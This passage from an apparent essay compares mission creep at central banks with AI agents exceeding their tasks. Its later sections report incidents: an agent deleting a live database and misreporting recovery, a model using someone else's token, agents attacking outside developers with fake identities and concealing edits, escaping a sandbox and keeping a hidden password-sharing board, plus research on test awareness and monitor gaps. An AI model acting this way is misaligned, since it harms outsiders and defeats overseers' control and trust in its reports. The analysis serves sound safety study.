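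Structural conditions peaked at about 16 per programme in 1998–99. The IMF began "streamlining" in 2001, and the average fell to about 12. It dropped sharply in 2008, when the IMF was phasing out one type of structural condition, but was back at 12.1 by 2014. That year Christine Lagarde, then head of the IMF, said of structural adjustment, "We don't do that any more." The median number of conditions of all kinds fell from about 42 a year in 1996–2007 to 33–35 just after the financial crisis, then rose to 44 in 2014.

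Kentikelenis and colleagues interpret this as "escalating commitment to hypocrisy", meaning that the IMF answered each round of criticism with new language and token reforms while its programmes stayed much the same. Their counts of conditions are good evidence that the retreat did not last. They acknowledge that the counts are a crude measure of intrusion, because a demand to privatise an industry counts the same as a demand for a new tax. The counts also cannot show who asked for the conditions.

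### Climate policy and the wording of mandates

Climate policy is a better test of how much a mandate's wording matters, because central banks with different mandates faced the same problem at the same time. The ECB went further than any other large Western central bank. Since January 2021 it has accepted as collateral certain bonds whose interest payments depend on environmental targets. In July 2021 it published a plan to include climate change in its forecasts, its risk checks and its choice of assets. That September it reported how some 4 million firms and 1,600 banks might fare under different climate scenarios.

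The ECB then changed which corporate bonds it bought. It had been buying them roughly in proportion to the market, a practice known as market neutrality. Energy companies, carmakers and other heavy emitters borrow a lot through bonds, so it held a lot of their debt. From October 2022 it scored companies on their past emissions, their plans to cut them and the quality of their disclosures. When old bonds matured, it put more of the money into companies with better scores. The total amount it bought did not change. In July 2022 it had also announced limits on the use of high emitters' bonds as collateral, which it later replaced with a plan to reduce the value it gives to bonds exposed to climate risk.

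The EU treaties gave the ECB two legal grounds for these measures. The first was its secondary objective of supporting the EU's general economic policies, which the treaties tie to a list of aims that includes a high level of environmental protection. The second was price stability itself. Droughts raise food prices, and carbon taxes raise energy prices. Losses on polluting firms could also weaken banks and the ECB's own balance sheet, which would interfere with the transmission of monetary policy.

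ECB officials argued that ignoring climate change would be a failure to do their job. Schnabel also questioned whether market neutrality was neutral. If market prices don't reflect the damage that emissions cause, a central bank that copies the market supports the same mistake. The EU had also already written its target of net-zero emissions by 2050 into law, so the ECB could say it was supporting a policy that elected politicians had chosen.

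Jens Weidmann, who led the Bundesbank until the end of 2021, objected that a central bank should not penalise or promote particular industries. Governments have better instruments, such as carbon prices, and voters can remove the people who set them. The objection is stronger because the treaty's list of aims also includes full employment, social justice and cultural diversity, and does not rank them. By choosing which aim to support and how much to support it, the ECB gained some of the goal independence that a narrow mandate is supposed to prevent.

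As Garicano pointed out, the argument from price stability has no obvious stopping point, since wars, ageing and migration also affect prices. It is a convincing reason to study climate change, because a bank that ignores droughts will forecast food prices badly, but a much less convincing reason to steer credit from one company to another. The ECB's purchases were too small compared with the world's emissions for anyone to claim plausibly that tilting them away from heavy emitters would change the weather enough to affect inflation. Protecting the ECB from losses is a better justification, but it would justify buying fewer risky bonds of every kind, not only those of heavy emitters.

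The Bank of England adopted a similar policy after the Treasury added the transition to a net-zero economy to its remit in March 2021. Later that year, the Bank began to favour greener companies in its corporate bond portfolio, which was much smaller than the ECB's. Hungary changed its central bank's statute in 2021 to include environmental sustainability. The ECB had no such instruction and inferred its role from its mandate, although the European Parliament had urged it to do more. The British instruction was easy to change. Campiglio, Deyris and colleagues (2025) note in *Warning words in a warming world* that the environment was absent from the remit for two years before returning in 2024.

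Unlike the ECB, the Fed addressed climate change mainly as a bank supervisor and did not tilt its bond purchases. It joined the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), an international group of central banks and supervisors, in December 2020 and set up two internal climate committees in 2021. In 2023 it ran a trial exercise with six large banks, and that October it and two other regulators issued guidance on climate risk for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. In January 2023 its chair, Jerome Powell, told a conference in Stockholm that without explicit legislation from Congress the Fed should not use its instruments to promote a greener economy. "We are not, and will not be, a 'climate policymaker,'" he said. At the same conference, Schnabel called for the ECB to go further.

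The difference in wording explains part of this. The Fed has no duty to support the government's general economic policies, so it couldn't use the ECB's first argument. But it could have used the second, since droughts raise food prices in the United States too. Politics probably mattered more. In March 2022 Sarah Bloom Raskin withdrew as President Biden's nominee for the Fed's top supervisory post after senators attacked her views on climate risk. As Wilson would have predicted, a central bank that values its autonomy had good reason to avoid the issue. The wording of a mandate determines which arguments an agency can use, but the agency still has to want to use them and expect to get away with it.

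Even the Fed's modest climate work did not last. The Fed left the NGFS in January 2025, three days before President Trump's second inauguration, saying the network's work had spread beyond the Fed's mandate. In October 2025 the three regulators withdrew their guidance.

### What central bankers talk about

Two large studies of speeches compare many more central banks. Campiglio and colleagues collected 35,487 speeches that officials at 131 central banks gave between 1986 and 2023, and translated the non-English ones into English. They searched for 104 climate-related terms, such as "carbon tax" and "green bond", and found at least one in 2,968 speeches. Such speeches rose from 30–60 a year in 2007–2016 to about 550 a year in 2021–2023.

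To find out why, they compared each central bank's climate talk with its responsibilities and its country's exposure to climate risk. Losses from floods, storms and other disasters made no detectable difference. By some measures, central banks in carbon-intensive economies talked somewhat more about climate. Institutional factors were more consistently associated with climate talk. Central banks talked more about climate when they had a larger role in supervising the financial system or belonged to the NGFS. Those more narrowly focused on price stability said less about climate-related financial risks.

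This supports the idea that a broad mandate lets a central bank take up more topics, but does not prove it. The comparison covers only 59 countries and stops in 2020, so it leaves out the three years that produced more than half of the climate speeches. It relies on changes within each country over time, but central bank mandates rarely change. The banks that joined the NGFS may also have been those that already planned to say more about climate.

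*What Do Central Bankers Talk About?* (Feldkircher, Koráb and Teliha, 2025) uses a different collection, the archive of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The archive contains only what central banks choose to submit. The researchers used software to sort 20,150 documents from January 1997 to April 2025 into 13 themes, including monetary policy, financial stability, digital payments and climate-related finance. Monetary policy and financial stability remained prominent throughout, and central banks everywhere spoke more about financial stability after the 2008 crisis. More independent banks spoke more about politically sensitive topics. That fits the ambition explanation, although independence may simply make it safer to answer questions that everybody is asking.

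Feldkircher and colleagues also describe earlier work by two of them on 112 central banks, in which the example of other central banks and the activism of governments explained climate talk better than formal sustainability mandates did. This is slightly at odds with the finding on broad mandates, but that finding was based on how far price stability came first, while the earlier work looked at whether the law mentioned sustainability. Together, the studies suggest that pressure and imitation can widen an agency's interests without any change in its instructions.

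Speeches are weak evidence of control, because a speech gives a central bank no new instrument and obliges nobody to act. Almost half of the climate speeches in the larger collection contained only one or two of the search terms, so some may have mentioned climate change only in passing. Officials may also raise the subject to reject a role in it. A search for "climate change" would count Powell's Stockholm speech as a climate speech, although he said the Fed should stay out. The ECB, by contrast, changed its corporate bond purchases with only a few technical announcements.

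Speeches can have some effect. In data from 41 countries, Campiglio and colleagues found that shares in greener firms did better than those in more polluting firms when central bankers talked more about climate. Investors may have expected new rules or purchases to follow. But officials often speak about climate when it is already in the news, such as during a summit, and the news could have moved the same shares.

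### Telling creep from doing the job

Decisions are better evidence of mission creep than speeches. Three questions help to classify a decision: whether the agency or its principal made it, whether it rested on an express instruction or on the agency's own inference from its goal, and whether anyone reversed it when the reason for it passed or the principal objected. Creep is most likely where the agency decided for itself, relied on its own inference and carried on afterwards.

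| Decision | Who decided | Authority | Reversed? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF's structural conditions | Staff proposed and the Board approved, under pressure from the US Treasury | The IMF's purpose of promoting growth | Cut after 2001, but back to about 12 per programme by 2014 | Mostly push, with some creep |
| World Bank's 45% climate target | Management, with support from major shareholders | The Bank's broad development purpose | Abandoned in 2026 under US pressure | Mostly push, later withdrawn |
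| Bank of England's greener bond portfolio | The Bank, after the Treasury changed its remit | Express instruction | The Bank had sold nearly all the bonds by mid-2023 | Push |
| ECB's greener bond purchases | The ECB | Its own reading of the treaty | Ended with the purchases, but climate remained in its plans for collateral | Creep, though the ECB disputes it |
| Fed's climate guidance for banks | The Fed and two other regulators | General duty to keep banks sound | Withdrawn in 2025 | Doing the job, or at most slight creep |

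An agency can do well on the first question by lobbying for its own instructions, as Carpenter's postal officials did, so it helps to know who proposed a change as well as who signed it. The answer to the question about authority depends on the baseline. Anyone who thinks the treaty's environmental clause is an instruction will count the ECB's purchases as part of its job.

Policy reversals need the most careful interpretation, because an agency can reverse course without having exceeded its mandate. The Bank of England and the ECB both stopped buying corporate bonds because inflation was high, not because anyone had ruled that greener purchases exceeded their powers. The Fed withdrew its climate-risk guidance after a change of government, although floods and fires threatened bank loans at least as much as before. The withdrawal is good evidence that the Fed responds to political pressure,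 but almost no evidence that it had exceeded its mandate.

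## Do narrow mandates give better results?

Economists expected narrow central bank mandates to lower inflation. Researchers can test this because most countries have rewritten their central bank laws at least once in the past fifty years. Their findings conflict, partly because they disagree about which mandates count as narrow.

### What an employment goal does to inflation

Garriga and Rodriguez ran the most direct test. They recorded the written objectives of central banks in 176 countries from 1985 to 2023, and compared laws that mention both price stability and employment with laws that mention price stability but not employment. Median inflation was about 6% with the employment goal and 3% without it. Median unemployment was about 7% with the goal and 6% without it.

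Governments do not choose mandates at random, so the gap might only reflect the kind of country that adds an employment goal. To account for this, the study uses entropy balancing, which reweights the comparison countries until they match the adopting countries on past inflation, income, trade, exchange rate policy and central bank independence. It then compares inflation in the two groups over time. By this method, adding an employment goal raises inflation by an average of 7.6 percentage points. Unemployment falls by 1.5 to 2 points in the second and third years, but the drop does not last.

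The study works with the logarithm of inflation, so it estimates a multiple, with inflation ending up about two and a half times as high. The 7.6-point rise is for a country that starts at the sample's median of 5.2% and reaches 12.8%. A country that started at 2% would reach only about 4.9%, while one that started at 20% would reach 49%.

Garriga and Rodriguez also use synthetic control, which compares each adopting country with a weighted mix of other countries that had a similar history of inflation. They apply it to the five countries that, by their count, adopted an employment goal and kept it: Argentina, Brazil, New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They estimate the effect at 3.5 to 4 points, about half the other estimate, although the conversion in one of their footnotes gives 4.8.

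Five countries are not many, and most of these are awkward cases:

- Argentina gave its central bank an employment goal in 2012, in a law that also let the bank lend more to the government. Prices more than doubled during 2023. The study controls for lending limits only as one part of a broader index, so it may blame the employment goal for inflation that came from financing the government.
- Britain's 1998 Act counts as the adoption of a dual mandate because it mentions employment. But the same Act put price stability first and made the Bank of England independent, so it is a poor example of a country loosening a narrow mandate.
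- New Zealand's employment goal coincided with the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, which pushed up inflation almost everywhere.
- The paper dates Brazil's goal to 2012, but the law that created it passed in 2021, so there is a mistake in either the text or the data.

Garriga and Rodriguez do not report estimates that leave out Argentina or any other single country. Their ordinary regressions on 97 countries found no effect that they consider significant. They argue that such regressions give misleading results when countries change their laws at different times, because countries that have already changed are in the comparison group. Statisticians recognise this problem, but an effect as large as 7.6 points would be more convincing if simpler methods also showed some sign of it.

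The paper's theory adds little support either. In the theory, a bank with an employment goal lets inflation rise further after each shock. But in the formulas as printed, inflation responds less to a shock when the bank cares more about jobs. And if shocks average zero, a stronger response to them makes inflation more variable without raising its average. An employment goal could plausibly raise inflation somewhat, but eight points is a poor forecast for a rich country with stable prices.

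### What a narrow mandate costs in a banking crisis

*The Economic Consequences of Banking Crises* (Hansen, 2021) looks at how central banks perform when banks are failing. It covers up to 142 countries from 1970 to 2012, leaving out the most authoritarian, and compares each country's economy during a crisis with its own record at other times. In crises where the central bank was more independent than average, unemployment rose about three times as much as in those where it was less independent, and credit and share prices fell further.

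The usual indexes of independence score a central bank higher if its mandate puts inflation first, so Hansen split the index in two. One part, "functional independence", covers protection from dismissal, control over policy and limits on lending to the government. The other scores the mandate from 1, where the law makes inflation essentially the only goal, to 6, where it lists economic goals but not inflation.

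Among central banks with high functional independence, crises caused the largest job losses where the mandate was strictest (a score of 1), and the losses shrank as the score rose. Real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) also fell further under looser mandates, which suggests that those banks did more to support the economy.

Hansen found no increase in inflation from a looser mandate where functional independence was high. Where it was low, each step up the scale raised inflation by about a tenth, for example from 5% to 5.5%. Hansen argues that modern central bankers already guard their reputation for fighting inflation, so putting inflation first in the law adds little discipline in normal times, but makes them slow to cut interest rates in a crisis and quick to raise them afterwards. The ECB raised rates in July 2008, two months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed,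 and twice more in 2011 during the euro crisis. The Fed fits the argument less well. Its mandate gives employment equal standing, yet worries about inflation also made it slow to cut rates in the summer of 2007.

The results hold when Hansen excludes North America and Western Europe, and when Hansen replaces each country's independence with a value predicted from similar countries. The findings on mandates are less certain. Central banks with high functional independence seldom have loose mandates, so the estimates for that combination probably rest on few cases, and the study could miss a moderate effect on inflation.

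### Why the two studies disagree

| | Garriga and Rodriguez | Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1985–2023 | 1970–2012 |
| What makes a mandate looser | The law mentions employment as well as price stability, whether or not it ranks them | The law gives inflation less priority |
| How the study describes the ECB's mandate | Price stability ranked above employment | Inflation only |
| Comparison | Countries that changed their mandate, against similar countries that did not | Each country, against its own past |
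| Effect of a looser mandate on inflation | About two and a half times as high | None detected where functional independence is high |

Both studies rely on Garriga's reading of central bank laws, so they differ mainly in how they sort the mandates. A law that puts price stability first and mentions employment second counts as broad for Garriga and Rodriguez but would be near the narrow end of Hansen's scale. Hansen's loosest mandates do not mention inflation, so Garriga and Rodriguez would not call them dual mandates.

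The periods also matter because Hansen's data end before many of the countries with dual mandates adopted them and before the inflation that followed the pandemic. Garriga and Rodriguez count fewer than five countries with dual mandates in 2000 and nearly fifteen in 2023, with most of the growth after 2010.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the statistical methods. Hansen's regressions resemble the ordinary ones that Garriga and Rodriguez ran but set aside, which also showed no significant effect on inflation. Those estimates, though imprecise, suggest that an employment goal raises inflation less where the central bank is more independent, which is close to what Hansen found.

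Both studies could also be right, because one measures average inflation over all years and the other measures job losses in crises. A central bank that tolerates a little more inflation may also respond faster when banks fail, which would fit the trade-off in Rogoff's model. A legislature would then have to make a political choice about how much inflation to accept to avoid deeper slumps.

### Giving a central bank a second job

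Many central banks also supervise commercial banks. A supervisor that fears bank failures might keep interest rates too low, so critics have long argued that combining the two jobs raises inflation. *Institutional Arrangements and Inflation Bias* (Lima, Gabriel and Lazopoulos, 2021) tested this with data on 25 industrial countries from 1960 to 2018.

Inflation was about 2.3 points lower where a separate body supervised the banks, and about 1 point lower after allowing for other influences such as trade and central bank independence. This simple comparison supports the critics, but it can overstate the effect of separation because it ignores the general trend. Average inflation in these countries fell from 13.5% in 1975 to around 2% in the 2000s, and more of them separated the two jobs towards the end of that fall.

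Inflation also tends to persist from one year to the next. Once the researchers accounted for the previous year's inflation, the effect of separation shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Their preferred method also estimates each country's response separately and allows for worldwide shocks, such as the oil crises of the 1970s. Using this method, they found no significant effect on the level of inflation or how much it varied.

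This is fairly good evidence against a large effect, but it cannot rule out a small one. Sixteen of the 25 countries never changed their arrangements during those six decades, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a change. The study also measured only inflation, not whether banks were safer under one arrangement than the other.

In a later summary of the research, Gabriel, Lazopoulos and Lima suggest that central banks, whatever their formal duties, care about the health of banks because monetary policy works through them. If so, taking supervision away from a central bank removes a task and some powers but may not change what the central bank pays attention to.

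### Does independence itself lower inflation?

The older and larger body of research concerns independence, but it is relevant to narrow mandates because most indexes of independence give them higher scores. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque studied 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, using an index based on 42 legal criteria, including a central bank's objectives, lending to the government and duty to report. The ECB, which published the paper, has an interest in the answer.

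The researchers' main measures were "excess money growth" and credibility, rather than inflation itself. Excess money growth is how much faster the money supply grows than the economy, and they define credibility as how close inflation comes to its target. Ten years after large reforms, countries had excess money growth about 2–3% lower than they would otherwise have had. The Cyprus Mail reported an estimate from an ECB blog post that an average reform raised credibility by 6% after ten years.

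Jung and colleagues used pressure from neighbouring countries to show that the reforms caused the improvement. A government is more likely to reform its central bank when others in the region have done so, and the researchers assume that the neighbours' laws do not affect its money growth in any other way. This assumption is questionable because neighbours often share economic shocks and copy each other's policies in other areas. The paper's estimates also vary widely. One links a 1% rise in the index to a 21% fall in excess money growth, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of only 2–3% after a large reform.

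The benefits came mainly from reforms before 2001. They were clear in democracies but not in autocracies, and weak or absent in countries that already had an inflation target. So the study gives little reason to expect much from further independence in most rich countries today.

Lim (2021), in *The Limits of Central Bank Independence for Inflation Performance*, doubts that independence lowers inflation. Countries with low inflation may simply be more willing to make their central banks independent, which would produce the usual pattern even if independence did nothing. Lim studied up to 147 economies from 1970 to 2012 and used democracy as Jung and colleagues used neighbours, because more democratic countries tend to have more independent central banks. Lim found that more independence led to higher inflation, the reverse of the usual pattern.

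Developing countries account for this result. Lim's explanation is that a central bank that discloses little can use its independence to pursue aims other than stable prices. That would be a kind of mission creep, but Lim infers it from inflation and transparency and did not observe banks taking on new activities.

The method also requires that democracy affect inflation only through central bank independence. Lim argues that lasting inflation requires the central bank's cooperation, since governments cannot otherwise pay for spending with new money. But voters and parliaments also influence taxes, wages and public debt, all of which can affect prices even when the central bank's legal status stays the same. Rich countries also differ too little in how democratic they are for the method to reveal much about them. Lim's study is a good reason to be cautious about claims for developing countries,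 but it does not overturn the evidence from established democracies.

### Results without a measure of power

These studies evaluate central banks by inflation, money growth, unemployment, credit and share prices. None of them measures whether a narrow mandate limits what a central bank comes to control.

Most of the data also come from the wording of laws, so they miss any growth in power without a change in the law. Garriga and Rodriguez classify the Fed the same way every year from 1985 to 2023, a period that includes all of its large bond purchases.

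Researchers could study power more directly. For each central bank and year, they could record which instruments it used, whom it lent to, what it bought and how much it held, then check whether these changed after its mandate narrowed or broadened. They would have to separate creep from push and allow for crises, which can lead a central bank to expand and a legislature to rewrite its mandate at the same time.

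Two existing findings come close to answering the question. Hansen's result on real interest rates suggests that a narrow goal can make a central bank use an instrument less forcefully, at least in a banking crisis. But it doesn't show whether those banks were slower to adopt new instruments, because it concerns one they already had. Jung and colleagues found that three parts of the law did most to restrain money growth: control over policy, clear objectives and limits on lending to the government. The lending limits restrict an instrument directly, but the study didn't test whether they work better with a narrow goal than alone.

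## Do AI agents go beyond the tasks they are given?

AI agents are easier to study than central banks because a developer can record every request an agent makes and often its written reasoning. In 2025 and 2026, companies, testers and users published many records of AI agents going beyond their instructions. Most cases were minor and some were simply mistakes, but a few looked more like mission creep.

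### Three ordinary cases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing without his permission. It deleted the application's live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating its agents' development databases from live ones.

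The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes a case in which the model had to submit a change to a shared code project but was not logged in. It searched for an access token, found one that it recognised as another person's, and used it instead of asking the user to log in.

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description,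 although the page gave no description. The police system marked the tip as spam. The police criticised Anthropic for taking more than two months to find and report the incident.

Lemkin's agent disobeyed a clear instruction but used only access it already had. Opus 4.6 was doing what its user wanted, but it used access nobody had given it. Haiku 4.5 arguably stayed within the letter of its instructions, because the people who wrote the list of bans had not thought of tip forms.

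### What METR's catalogue counts

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps the best-known collection of such cases, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In June 2026 it contained 44 incidents in which an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR grades each incident for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, which is what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Honest mistakes do not count as overreach.

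Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the bottom, the agent stays within its task. Higher up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down. A Claude model then ranks the incidents inside every tier. An incident ranks higher for overreach if a person would have found the agent's feat more difficult, and higher for deception if the user would have had more trouble uncovering it.

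Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

The catalogue cannot show how often AI agents overreach, because it doesn't count the tasks on which they didn't. METR also chose the cases partly because they were interesting. It took 18 from its own tests, where it had judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, and companies supplied two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may only mean that it publishes more detail. The figure of 25 out of 44 also cannot show how often overreach comes with deception, because deceptive cases are more likely to seem worth recording.

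*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a search of roughly 141,000 records of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, or about one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in records that the search had missed, and then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds without finding another as serious.

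This rate is low partly because Anthropic counted only serious intrusions. The count also leaves out any cases that went unnoticed, and Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million records that its first scan flagged.

### A security test that reached real people

The fullest record of an AI agent overstepping its task comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026 it was testing seven models on a common type of exercise, in which an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving one of the test systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

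In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It invented several people to press a maintainer, a volunteer who looks after the code, to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance, not a technical barrier, prevented a worse outcome.

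Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models never overstepped, but they had only 44 runs between them, an average of about nine each. A model that oversteps in one run out of ten would still have almost a 40% chance of not overstepping in nine runs. The nine runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used.

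The conditions of the test encouraged this behaviour. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. No system monitored the runs in real time. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In a number of runs, the instructions also wrongly ruled out the intended solution, so the agent could not complete the task within the rules.

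Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that in the run with the worst attack, Mythos 5 tried permitted approaches first and turned to outsiders when those failed. But the mistaken instructions cannot fully explain the overstepping, because AISI's agents also overstepped in other runs where they had what they needed to finish the task properly.

### Replaying the attack

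AISI and Anthropic both reran parts of the episode offline. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) examined why the model had behaved as it did. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started from an early point, but in only 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that the attack had a kind of "momentum".

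UK AISI took a different approach in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) and the longer paper behind it, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). During long tasks, software periodically replaces the full record with a summary so that the model has room to continue. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue with simulated tools.

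With all 16 additions in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. But when the researchers questioned the model directly, about four additions were enough for it to usually answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they gave the same answer. The models' answers therefore did not reliably predict what they would do.

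When the researchers added an explicit order not to attack, the model stopped in 22 of 25 replays and continued in the other three. The order worked far better than facts from which the model could have inferred a prohibition, but someone has to foresee an action to prohibit it.

A reminder about real people greatly reduced attacks in Anthropic's early replays but had no effect in AISI's. Timing probably explains much of the difference, since AISI intervened when the model was about to submit the code, and Anthropic's later interventions also failed. The method may also matter, because Anthropic altered the model's reasoning, while AISI gave the model new facts and let it draw its own conclusion.

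Mythos 5 often drew the convenient conclusion from such facts that the maintainer was simulated. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the maintainer was real, they found 15 kinds of bad argument in its answers, all supporting that conclusion. For example, 90% of the answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was part of the test, though many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the people in its path must be part of the exercise. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they could not test this without access to the training data.

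A central bank can describe almost any purchase as a way to repair its transmission channel, and that claim may be hard to check. The agents' arguments in these replays were easier to check, and many were plainly wrong, but such arguments can still mislead an overseer who relies on the agent's own account. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

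Experts disagree about how much of this to blame on the models. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that similar behaviour has appeared at several developers, all of which have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the common failure in the recent incidents was a lack of monitoring.

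Mitchell's point is a good reason not to assume that agents would attack strangers in everyday use. It applies less well to the case of the borrowed access token, because nobody had asked that model to break into anything. It also doesn't explain why models attacked targets that, when asked, they described as out of scope. Martin and Hobbhahn can both be right, because a monitor could have stopped the July attack without changing the model's tendency to attempt it.

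### Are newer models better?

To see whether Mythos 5 was a special case, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated security exercises and ran each of eight models two to five times on every exercise. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it held back, the explanation in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
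|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, while the attack rate of OpenAI's models rose with each new one. GPT-5.5 had a clean record, but it held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room, so its measured rate may be too low. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tools were returning invented results. It may behave differently when it believes the results are real, though the attacks were outside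 its instructions either way.

The improvement in Anthropic's models is also uncertain. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be a test of its conduct, while the later Claude models considered this much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't suspect one. In Anthropic's own replays, newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, but this evidence has a similar weakness because they were continuing a record that another model had produced.

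Test awareness has continued to rise. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reports that in 43% of audit records the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. The three earlier models in the comparison did so in 32% to 36% of records. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Attempted attacks have become rarer in tests of Anthropic's models, but nobody has yet shown that the same is true in ordinary use.

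### Four causes of overreach

Four simple causes explain most of these cases, and some cases have more than one. None of the cases has to be explained by an AI agent wanting power for itself.

An agent may look for another way to do its task when it is blocked, as Opus 4.6 did when it lacked a login. Its instructions may leave a boundary unclear, as with the tip form in Philadelphia. It may be too helpful and do more than anyone asked. In a statistics project inside Anthropic, for example, Claude got around a paywall to collect vote totals from the state of Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do, according to Bot Mutiny. Finally, an agent may acquire things that make its later work easier, such as shared tools or stolen passwords.

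OpenAI reported the clearest example of an agent pursuing an advantage. In July 2026, its models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI researchers later said that the agents had turned an internal software store into a message board, where for weeks they shared passwords, attack methods and assignments. OpenAI deleted the board, cancelled the passwords and rebuilt the system. According to Scientific American, the agents then recreated the board another way and resumed working together.

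The test for mission creep at public agencies also applies to AI agents. An agent's overreach most resembles mission creep when the agent chose the step itself, inferred that it had permission, and, after the principal objected, kept or recovered what it had gained.

| Case | Main cause | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | A wrong action despite a clear order | Plain error; the agent gained no new access |
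| Opus 4.6 and the access token | Blocked task | Creep on a small scale |
| Haiku 4.5's police tip | Unclear boundary | Plain error, partly by the people who wrote the instructions |
| Claude and the Georgia paywall | Excess helpfulness | Creep on a small scale |
| Anthropic's four intrusions | False information about the test | Mostly error |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Blocked task in some runs | Creep, by a series of steps towards the same goal |
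| OpenAI's message board | Pursued advantage | The closest match to creep at an agency |

Claude's four intrusions are the hardest to classify. Anthropic had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to real systems. An agent that believes what it was told is staying within its scope as it understands it. However, Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found Mythos 5's reasoning in its incident was biased towards treating targets as simulated, so the false information was probably not the only cause.

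How much damage an agent does is a poor guide to whether mission creep occurred. Lemkin's agent did more damage than the one that borrowed a token, but it ended with no more access than it had before. Creep at a central bank can build up over years, while an AI agent usually loses its access when the task ends. In AISI's test and at OpenAI, however, the gains could outlast a single run because agents left accounts, passwords and messages where others could find them.

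## Does a narrow goal by itself limit what a capable AI agent controls?

An AI agent can have a reason to seek more access without valuing access for its own sake, because access helps with almost any task. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that even AI systems with harmless goals would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and gather resources "unless explicitly counteracted".

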